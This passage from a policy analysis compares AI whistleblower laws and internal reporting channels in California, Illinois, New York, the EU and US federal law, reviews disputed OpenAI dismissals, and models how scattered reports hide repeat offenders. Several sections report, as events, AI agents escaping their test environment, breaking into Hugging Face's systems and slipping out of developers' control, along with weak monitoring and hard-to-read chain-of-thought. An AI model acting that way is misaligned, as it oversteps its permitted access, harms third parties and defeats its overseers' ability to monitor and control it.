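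The company then guesses who he is, since only five covered employees worked on that model, and his manager removes him from the project. If he sues under SB 53, he must show that he had reasonable cause for his belief, and a court might well decide that a second-hand story was not enough. He would then have no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though he used the channel properly. The general whistleblower law wouldn't help him, because it also requires reasonable cause.

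The tester would have a much stronger position if he had read the test log first, even if he had misunderstood it. LawAI regards reasonable cause as a fairly generous standard because the person reporting doesn't have to be right. But someone who searches for evidence before reporting may break the company's rules on access to confidential files. A company could remove this dilemma by promising in its own policy not to retaliate against anyone who reports in good faith.

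### Proof and penalties

If the tester meets the standard, SB 53 helps him considerably in court. He must show that his report more likely than not contributed to his removal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have removed him anyway for legitimate reasons unrelated to the report. This matters because an employer can nearly always point to another reason, as OpenAI did when it dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026.

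He can also ask the court to stop the retaliation before the case ends. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. If the judge orders the company to stop, an appeal does not suspend the order. If he wins the case, the court can make the company pay his legal fees.

California's Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. These fines don't cover failure to provide an anonymous channel. For retaliation, LawAI puts the maximum fine at $10,000 per violation. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so damages and court orders are probably a better deterrent.

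### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's channel rules almost word for word, including the monthly updates, the quarterly sharing and the exception for accused officers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's SB 53 already contains the anonymous process, although a law firm alert, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, describes it as an improvement on California's approach.

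The more important difference is in Illinois's general Whistleblower Act. It protects an employee who tells a supervisor, principal officer or board member about a substantial and specific danger, if she believes in good faith that the danger exists. SB 315 also adds protection for good-faith disclosures of violations of the new law. The tester would therefore have a better chance in Illinois if he had told a supervisor. If he had used the anonymous channel, he might have to argue that whoever received the report counts as a supervisor.

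Illinois's SB 315 is weaker than California's law in other respects. It leaves out California's rules on legal fees, the burden of proof and early court orders. It also creates no right to sue, so someone who reports a concern would have to rely on the older Whistleblower Act. SB 315 defines a covered employee slightly more narrowly too. It counts a theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, which weakens the argument that all information security staff are covered employees.

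Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, but the list of punishable failures again omits the reporting channel. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must check compliance with the framework rules and assess the company's internal controls, but the law does not specifically require a review of the channel. The duty to have a framework also starts in 2028, so skipping a test in 2027 would not by itself violate that part of the law.

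New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day as SB 315. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act's final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no section on whistleblowers or internal channels. Davis Wright Tremaine's statement that New York "lacks whistleblower provisions entirely" is therefore accurate for the RAISE Act but misleading as a description of New York law.

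Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors, according to the text reproduced in the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. A contractor who tests models in New York can therefore be protected when reporting a danger that would harm far fewer than 50 people, while one in California has no comparable protection.

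Section 740 does not require an employer to offer an anonymous channel. Before going to a public body, the reporter must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem, which may be difficult for someone who wants to stay anonymous. She can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably believes that the supervisor would destroy evidence.

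### The European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards that member states must write into their own laws. Under Article 8, which Better Regulation reproduces, private companies with 50 or more workers must provide an internal reporting channel for their workers and may open it to contractors. A company can run the channel itself or hire an outside firm to do so, according to a summary from the European Parliament.

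The Directive's chapter on *Internal Reporting and Follow-up* requires companies to acknowledge a report within seven days and to have an impartial person or department follow it up. They must keep confidential the identities of the reporter and anyone else named in the report, including the accused. They must also give the reporter feedback within three months, as Ethics Portal's *EU Directive 2019/1937 on whistleblower protection adopted* notes. California requires more frequent updates but does not require the investigator to be impartial. The Directive also requires companies to keep a record of every report, but only for as long as is necessary and proportionate.

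The EU protects a wider group of people than California does. Contractors, former staff and job applicants can all qualify if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. The protection also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for family members a real weakness, because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The EU is less strict on anonymity, since each member state decides whether companies must accept anonymous reports.

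The Directive covers breaches of particular EU laws rather than dangers in general. The EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of the Act itself, in a provision that appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission said that people who report these breaches would be protected against retaliation from 2 August 2026. Skipping a test could be a breach, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks.

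Staff can also report directly to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Its online tool lets them answer follow-up questions without giving their names, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* explains. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists signs of a healthy risk culture. These include staff actively using internal channels, the company acting appropriately on their reports, and management reminding workers of the whistleblower policy every year. A developer can follow the code without showing every sign, but active use is a useful standard because a company can meet it only if people trust the channel.

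An engineer in San Francisco could not normally rely on any of this to challenge her dismissal, but a colleague doing the same work in Dublin or Paris could.

| | California | Illinois | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | SB 53 | SB 315 | Labor Law section 740 | Directive 2019/1937 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Already in force | For AI Act breaches, August 2026 |
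| Who must provide a channel | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Private companies with 50 or more workers |
| Anonymous reports | Required | Required | No rule | Member states decide |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | Monthly | No rule | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback in 3 months |
| Reports to the board | Quarterly | Quarterly | No rule | No rule |
| Belief needed for protection | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause, or good faith under the Whistleblower Act | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
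| Contractors protected | No | Not by SB 315 | Many | Yes |

### US federal law

The closest federal equivalent to these channel rules is in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. The duty applies to Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, because they are listed. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they published their current reporting policies. A private developer would come under the duty if it listed its shares.

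Even at a listed company, the engineer would have no right to report through this procedure, because a skipped safety test is not an accounting matter. The act is still a useful precedent because it puts independent directors in charge of the channel, rather than the executives whose decisions staff might question.

A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, gives whistleblowers stronger remedies, but the Supreme Court has limited who can use them. Paul Somers, an executive at the property company Digital Realty Trust, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law. The company dismissed him before he had contacted the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the commission.

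Sarbanes-Oxley protects staff at listed companies who report suspected securities fraud internally. But they have much less time to file a retaliation complaint than under Dodd-Frank, which also awards double back pay rather than single. Someone who knows the law therefore has a reason to contact the regulator before using the company's own channel, or at the same time, even if an AI developer would prefer to hear about problems first.

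Neither act covers a danger from an AI model that involves no financial wrongdoing. Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers or violations to the government or within the company, but it would not require developers to run a channel. The bill had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues published their 2026 article on what Congress should do.

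Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump issued an executive order against the state AI laws he considered most burdensome, and its directives included potential lawsuits against states, according to the law firm Davis Polk. An article on Mondaq lists possible arguments against state laws, including that they interfere with interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade the courts or Congress.

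SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress overrode state AI laws without replacing their whistleblower rules, the duty to provide an anonymous channel could disappear in California and Illinois. General laws such as section 1102.5 would probably survive because they are not specific to AI. But they would help AI staff less, because breaking a published safety framework might no longer be a violation of law that staff could report.

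## Do staff use the channels, and what happens when they do?

Nobody outside the AI developers knows how many reports their channels receive. AIWI's *AI Companies*, probably from 2025, compares OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral, none of which had published the outcomes of reports. The Future of Life Institute found no such figures in 2026 either.

AI developers could probably produce yearly counts of reports, investigations and substantiated allegations without much work. California already requires large developers to give their directors quarterly updates, so somebody at each company has to collect the reports. Publishing the yearly counts would reveal no trade secrets. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports.

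The remaining evidence consists of remarks by insiders, research on other industries and a few disputed dismissals. It suggests that AI staff do raise safety concerns, but often on Slack, in meetings or directly with executives. None of the best-known cases clearly involved a developer's formal channel.

### What staff know about the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that a large share of interviewees did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One survey respondent who knew little about the procedures wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

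At least one former insider said that managers were automatically notified when a member of their team attended training on internal reporting. If that is right, an engineer at that company who wanted to learn how to complain about her manager couldn't attend the training without him knowing.

AIWI doesn't say how many people responded or what it asked them. It also exists to support whistleblowers, so people with a bad experience had more reason to talk to it. The remarks therefore can't show what share of AI staff distrust their channels. In *Call on AI Companies*, the 2025 post announcing its campaign, AIWI said it had an "okay" impression of at least one company's system, but that neither insiders nor AIWI really knew how well the systems worked.

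A better survey would not be difficult to run. An independent pollster could ask everyone at a developer whether they had seen a possible breach of a safety rule in the past year, whom they told and what happened next. The pollster could also ask where they would go if their manager waived a required test. If half the engineers could not answer, the company would know it had a problem, regardless of its written policy.

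AI staff are willing to express worries in public, but that is weak evidence of whether they would use a hotline, because signing a letter about the whole industry with many colleagues is much less risky than accusing one's own manager. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading developers (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

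### Why a high number of reports can be a good sign

If OpenAI announced that it had received 200 reports last year, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was good or bad. Research on other industries suggests it could well be good.

AIWI quotes a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports tended to face fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved tended to be smaller. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of wrongdoing, one would expect the opposite. A plausible explanation is that staff at these companies spoke up early and managers fixed problems before a regulator or court became involved. However, the link may not be causal. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, in which case the reports themselves could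 have had little effect on fines and lawsuits.

Suppose two AI developers have 1,000 employees each. At the first, managers break safety rules 20 times in a year, and staff report 15 of the breaches through the internal channel. At the second, managers break the rules 40 times, and staff report 10. The second company receives fewer reports even though it has twice as many breaches, because its staff report only a quarter of them.

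When reports increase, a company can partly tell whether staff trust the channel more or have more problems to report by looking at where the reports come from. If the number rises across all teams after a training campaign, staff have probably become more willing to report. If nearly all the new reports concern one team, a problem in that team is the more likely explanation. Sometimes both are true, for example when a new compliance officer earns people's trust and they tell her about a manager who has been breaking the rules for years.

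Other common measures are ambiguous too. A high share of anonymous reports may mean that people are afraid to give their names, or that the anonymous form is the easiest one to find. The share of reports that are substantiated may fall because staff have started to report weaker suspicions, or because investigators have become worse at their jobs. Several years of figures and a staff survey would be far more informative than one number.

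The George Washington University result only partly applies to AI developers. Fines and lawsuits are reasonable measures of harm when the problem is accounting fraud or discrimination. But many AI safety concerns don't involve breaking the law, so a developer could ignore them for years without paying a fine. The most serious failures may also be too rare for anyone to compare their frequency across a handful of companies.

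AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. Among those that had lost money through misconduct, a third uncovered more than 80% of the loss through their reporting channels. However, EQS sells reporting software, and companies can only count the losses they have discovered. The survey also measures financial damage rather than safety concerns, such as an engineer's worry that colleagues are using an untested model.

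### Do internal reporters face more retaliation?

Citing research by Kohn and colleagues, AIWI warns staff who are deciding whether to report internally that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. It adds that raising concerns internally "may actually increase" the risk of retaliation.

The percentage of retaliation victims who reported internally is not enough to tell whether internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator. The comparison also requires knowing what share of all reporters go to their employer. Suppose 1,000 people report problems, 950 to their employer and 50 directly to a regulator. If one in ten people in each group suffers retaliation, 95 of the 100 victims will be internal reporters, even though both routes are equally risky.

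The table below assumes that internal reporters make up exactly 90% of retaliation cases and shows how much the conclusion depends on that share.

| Share of all reporters who report internally | Risk for internal reporters compared with others |
|---|---|
| 75% | Three times as high |
| 90% | The same |
| 97% | A little over a quarter as high |

The closest available figure comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays awards to people whose information helps it enforce the law. According to AIWI, the commission's 2021 report to Congress showed that three quarters of award recipients had first tried to address the problem internally. If the same were true of all reporters, internal reporting would look three times as risky.

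But everyone who received an award had eventually gone to the commission. The figure leaves out people who reported internally and stopped there because the company fixed the problem or they gave up. Including them would raise the share, perhaps to 90% or well above, and the extra risk could disappear or even reverse.

Retaliation cases are also a poor measure of retaliation. Someone whose manager moves her to a duller project, the kind of treatment AIWI's survey respondent expected, may never hire a lawyer. The term "internal whistleblowers" can cover both people who complained to their boss and people who used a hotline, so the figure does not show how safe a formal channel is.

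Internal reporting could still be the riskier choice. An employer can't punish a reporter it doesn't know about, and it is less likely to learn of a confidential tip to a regulator than of a complaint to the reporter's boss. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, particularly those run by company lawyers, because the lawyers must act in the company's interest. This argument is stronger than the statistic because it rests on the lawyers' duties. It is weaker when the concern is a danger that breaks no law, since the company may be the only one able to act.

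### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Some internal warnings reach the right people and still change nothing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent to Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. According to the letter, months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that release deadlines required quick testing. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times.

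The employees' concern looks well founded in hindsight. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that its new monitoring tools had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it tested the tools. A monitor is also less useful if it flags hundreds of harmless test runs.

A confidential channel might not have helped here. When OpenAI reviews a safety concern, it considers whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and executives who had heard the warning could reasonably say they did. A formal report would still have left a dated record, and Compliance could have taken the matter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, whose members might have weighed the launch date differently.

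The record would also have been useful afterwards. Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter, had already written to OpenAI about its security, and the company replied on 31 August. The lawmakers complain that this reply did not mention the employees' warnings. The omission may have been deliberate, or the people who drafted the reply may not have known about the conversation because nobody had logged it.

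California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these incidents occurred, OpenAI could test its reporting system by comparing its list of incidents with its log of staff concerns, to see how often somebody had warned about the weakness beforehand and what management did in response. A court or a regulator could ask for the same comparison.

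### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He worked on its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than humans. Silicon UK reported that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, but that it was not clear what they were supposed to have leaked.

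Aschenbrenner disputes this. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He had raised concerns about the company's security with the board, and he claims that OpenAI used the alleged leak as a pretext to punish him for doing so. He says OpenAI also objected when he told outsiders, including a think tank, that he expected the most advanced AI to become a government project. He says such conversations were normal at the company.

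Both sides could be partly right. An employee can share a document he shouldn't have, and managers who resent him for going to the board can welcome the excuse to dismiss him. The best test would be what happened to colleagues who had shared similar documents with outside researchers. His account becomes much more convincing if they kept their jobs. If OpenAI dismissed them too, the memo probably had little to do with his dismissal.

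Aschenbrenner's case cannot show whether the Integrity Line works, because OpenAI opened the line in the same month it dismissed him. His case is more relevant to proposals to give staff direct access to the board, one of the requests in the open letter of June 2024. He had already reached the board, but if his account is accurate, that access did not protect him from managers who could still dismiss him.

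### The executive dismissed in January 2026

The senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had objected to a product launch weeks earlier. She denies the company's allegation that she discriminated against a male employee. The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it appears, because a safety executive's job involves objecting to things, so almost any dismissal would come soon after an objection. It would be more useful to know when the discrimination complaint was made, whether the people who judged it knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had treated other managers after similar complaints.

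OpenAI also had duties to the male employee. If he complained about her, he too was reporting a concern, and the company had to consider his complaint even though she had raised safety concerns. A rule that made anyone who criticised a launch immune from discipline would be unfair to their colleagues and would encourage people in trouble to find something to criticise. A better safeguard would be to have someone outside the executive's chain of command, preferably answering to the board, review the evidence before the company dismisses a person who has recently raised a safety concern.

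### Wang, Korbak and Balesni

The best-documented case began with a leak investigation. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on AI safety and had spoken publicly about the risks. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

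*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what the researchers did inside the company. Balesni was worried about new model designs that would make it harder to read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. He shared a proposal for avoiding such designs, written by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. He posted it in a Slack channel with two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

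By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, led the inquiry and hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak told colleagues METR would not get enough access. A vice president wanted to be sure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

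On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Looking for the source, OpenAI's security investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt. A week later OpenAI called all three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

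The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted within the company's norms at the time and had contacted outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to maintain open discussion with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations.

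OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express reproduces. It denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It accepted the letter's point about monitoring and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe the breach.

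The table sets out the main disagreements, as Hindustan Times and KJZZ report them.

| | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke policies on sensitive information more than once | They pushed for safety and worked with outside groups |
| Messages on Signal | The company had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Korbak says disappearing messages are basic security practice in Silicon Valley |
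| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | Wang says OpenAI gave this as the reason for dismissing her |
| Work with METR | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says OpenAI blamed how he communicated with METR and gave no details |

Wang says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and that the IT team did not remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and immediately told the executive. Her account is detailed, and OpenAI could check it against its IT records. The company's position is harder to assess because OpenAI says her access was acceptable but does not explain what was unacceptable.

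### How strong is each side's case?

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and someone had apparently talked to a journalist. An employer that suspects a leak has to ask questions, even if the suspects are its most outspoken critics. OpenAI also claims to have unreleased evidence, and it may have good reasons to keep details of a personnel case private.

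But those reasons don't explain why the researchers received no written account of what they had done. Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reasons only verbally. A written explanation to each of the three would have let them contest specific allegations without exposing anyone. Without one, outsiders can't distinguish a serious breach from a vague accusation.

The dispute is harder to resolve because the messages were set to disappear, so they can't be used to prove a leak or to clear the researchers. OpenAI could reasonably find it suspicious that researchers had discussed sensitive work this way, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy.

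Much depends on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says the researchers violated "clear policies". The researchers say the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented and the company made up its procedures as it went along. If they are right, an employee could break a rule in good faith, and OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of such mistakes. The company could strengthen its case considerably by showing the researchers, or an independent reviewer, the rules in force in August and the messages or documents that broke them.

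Anthropic has since shown what a clearer rule could look like. According to Hindustan Times, it agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems. It said its employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures. An employee might still disagree with the exceptions, but would know what they could share before talking to an evaluator.

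*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) criticises OpenAI for promising to share information with outside evaluators and then reportedly dismissing people for doing so. These actions don't necessarily conflict, because a company can welcome approved evaluators and still punish staff who share secrets without permission. The criticism would be much stronger if Balesni did have permission to talk to Greenblatt, a question OpenAI did not address in its statement of 9 October.

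The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. Scripps News reports that Balesni believes the company dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. His former colleagues can't check this. If they don't know which message or meeting led to the dismissals, their safest course is to avoid outside researchers and perhaps to criticise less. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues were already afraid to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey that confirms his claim, but staff in that position would have good reason to be cautious.

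### Whether anyone used the formal channel

None of these accounts mentions that the people OpenAI dismissed had filed a report with the Integrity Line or a formal complaint with Compliance. Aschenbrenner went to the board. Balesni used Slack and spoke to a board member and an executive. Korbak raised the question of METR's access internally. The two employees who worried about monitoring told executives. Any of them may also have filed a formal report that never became public.

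The cases therefore can't show that using the formal channel leads to dismissal, or that it protects anyone. They are also a very selective sample, because the public rarely hears about reports that a company handled well.

One weakness of the informal route that OpenAI recommends for safety concerns is that someone who uses it may later have to prove what she said, when, and which managers knew. A Slack message helps, but only if she can still retrieve it after losing access to her account. Sending Compliance a short note after a conversation with an executive would create a record without accusing anyone, though some people would understandably worry about how their manager might react.

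In their October letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. A company can answer no to this if it denies that those were its reasons for a dismissal. It would be more useful to ask how many people who raised safety concerns in the past two years have since left, for any reason.

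AIWI suggests that companies publish a figure of this kind for people who file reports. If 10% of all staff leave a developer in a typical year but 30% of those who file reports leave within a year of doing so, its directors should find out why. Comparing people in similar jobs would make the figure fairer, since unhappy employees may be more likely both to report and to resign. But the figure can only include people whose concerns the company recorded, so someone like Balesni, who raised his on Slack, might not be counted.

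## How can informal confidential handling hide repeat offenders?

Suppose the engineer's manager waives a required safety test three times in two years, on three different models, and a different person notices each time. The engineer mentions the first waiver to his boss over lunch. A researcher on another team asks a colleague in compliance whether the second model should have had the test, and learns that it should. A contractor tells her own employer about the third waiver. Each has told a sensible person, who keeps the conversation confidential. As a result, nobody else at the company knows that the manager has done this three times.

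### How the pattern gets lost

The concerns reach different people because reporters go to whoever they trust. OpenAI's policy gives staff a choice of recipients, which makes it easier to speak up. This becomes a problem if the recipients never compare what they have heard. A boss who takes confidentiality seriously won't repeat a lunch conversation to compliance, so discretion can make it less likely that anyone will connect two accounts of the same manager.

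An informal process leaves no record that other people can search. A boss who handled an earlier complaint over lunch may remember it well, but nobody else knows to ask him about it.

Each recipient therefore judges a single incident, which usually has an innocent explanation. Perhaps the model closely resembled one the team had already tested, or the test system was down that week. An investigator who saw all three waivers could ask why the test system was always down for this manager's projects.

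Sometimes a record exists but the people deciding the next case don't use it. *A Systematic Look at a Serial Problem* (Cantalupo and Kidder, 2018), a study of professors accused of harassing students, describes how this could happen at the University of California. A graduate student complains about a professor but doesn't want a disciplinary hearing, so the dean writes the professor a memo recording the concern. A few years later, another student complains. Faculty committees at Berkeley tended to exclude such memos from the evidence because of a three-year time limit, while committees at some other campuses tended to admit them. Both practices are defensible, since nobody had tested the first complaint, but at Berkeley the second student's case would look isolated.

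Settlements can have the same effect. If a company pays a reporter to drop a complaint and both sides promise silence, she can't tell the next person that it happened before. Cantalupo and Kidder quote the legal scholar Linda Hamilton Krieger, who notes that over 95% of civil cases settle before trial and that the impact of routine confidentiality agreements "can hardly be overstated". The company still knows about the settlement, but that helps only if the lawyers who hold the file let compliance staff search it. The exit agreements that OpenAI used until May 2024 could also have silenced people, because describing a manager's conduct might have counted as criticising the company.

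Finally, the boss who heard about the first waiver may join a competitor, leaving nobody who remembers it. The accused may move too, which US universities call "passing the harasser". A west coast university disciplined a professor of Spanish in 2015 for repeated misconduct towards students. It learned of similar complaints at his previous university only because he admitted to them. Cantalupo and Kidder found 10 such moves in 219 cases from the press, and they think there were many more, because news coverage often leaves out what happened at an earlier employer. A manager could also move between AI developers, and the new employer may never hear about the waived tests.

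### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much a company can lose by keeping reports apart. Suppose one person causes six separate incidents, and the probability that somebody reports any one of them is 0.3. If every report goes to one central register, the probability that the register receives at least two is:

1 − 0.7^6 − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7^5 ≈ 0.58

The calculation subtracts the chance that nobody reports anything, which is about 12%, and the chance of exactly one report, which is about 30%.

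Now suppose each report goes at random to one of ten handlers who don't compare notes. With two reports, the chance that both reach the same handler is 10%. With three, the chance that at least two do is 28%, and with four it is about 50%. Weighting these figures by the probability of each number of reports gives an overall chance of 12%. So in 46 out of 100 such cases, the company has received enough reports to notice a pattern, but no individual handler has.

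| Separate handlers | Chance that one of them sees two or more reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 12% |

Encouraging staff to report more is a poor substitute for bringing the reports together. If the probability of a report rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the ten handlers would still have only a 31% chance of spotting the repetition, about half the register's chance at the lower rate. Dividing reports among handlers also delays detection. The chance of spotting the repetition passes 50% at the sixth incident with the register, but only at the fourteenth with ten handlers.

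The calculation assumes that each incident is equally likely to be reported, that one person's decision to report doesn't affect anyone else's, that reporters choose handlers independently and at random, and that handlers never forget or leave. Real reporters often talk to each other, and many may go to the same trusted person in human resources, so 12% could be too pessimistic. But if the accused is powerful enough to frighten everyone, the probability of a report may be far below 0.3, and even the register will probably miss him.

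A second report about the same person is a reason to look at both incidents together, but it doesn't prove that the person is a repeat offender. A manager with 200 staff will attract more complaints than one with five, and some will be mistaken.

### Martin Philbert at the University of Michigan

Martin Philbert joined the University of Michigan in 1995 and rose to dean of its School of Public Health and then, in 2017, to provost, one of the university's most senior posts. The law firm WilmerHale later investigated him for the university and found that he had sexually harassed students and employees for two decades, according to The University Record's *Report details decades of sexual misconduct by former provost Philbert*.

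Michigan Public's *U of M officials knew of multiple sexual misconduct complaints* (2020) reports that several senior officials, including former president Mary Sue Coleman, had heard allegations against him. They failed to stop him, and the university kept promoting him.

Philip Hanlon, an earlier provost of the university, was one of the people who received information. The Dartmouth's *Hanlon knew of sexual misconduct claims against Michigan administrator while provost* (2020) reports that WilmerHale found he "did not dismiss" what he heard and made careful inquiries. But the firm concluded that he should have turned to the trained investigators in the university's Office of Institutional Equity. A conscientious official can look into one allegation and find too little to act on, whereas an office that handles all such complaints at least has a record of it when the next one arrives.

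The women Philbert had harassed eventually connected their cases themselves. Deadline Detroit reported that the investigation began after the university's president received an anonymous letter from a woman who said she represented a group. The group had come together "to corroborate and share our stories". Some of the allegations went back to 2005. The university placed Philbert on leave in January 2020 and stripped him of the provost title in March, according to The University Record's *Schlissel apologizes to all affected by Philbert misconduct, for U-M failings*.

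Investigators in an inquiry like this already know that the man is an offender, so they will find warnings that his superiors missed, and they don't examine the rumours about other professors that turned out to be wrong. The case shows how warnings can go unconnected for years, but not how often this happens.

An AI developer has an advantage over a university in finding repeat offenders, because a safety test should leave a log, while harassment often leaves no record except people's memories. Even if nobody complained, the developer could list every model that went into internal use without a required test and see which managers approved each one. This only works if the company knows which tests it required, and it wouldn't catch an executive who misleads the board in conversation.

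### How much misconduct comes from repeat offenders?

Linking reports is worth the effort only if a fair amount of misconduct comes from repeat offenders. Cantalupo and Kidder examined over 300 cases in which US professors were accused of sexually harassing students: 219 from news reports, 57 from lawsuits and federal investigations, and 28 from court cases brought by dismissed professors. In 53% of the cases, the professor had allegedly harassed more than one person. The figure was 47% for the news reports and 51% to 60% for the lawsuits and federal investigations, depending on whether one counts cases where the evidence only implied other victims.

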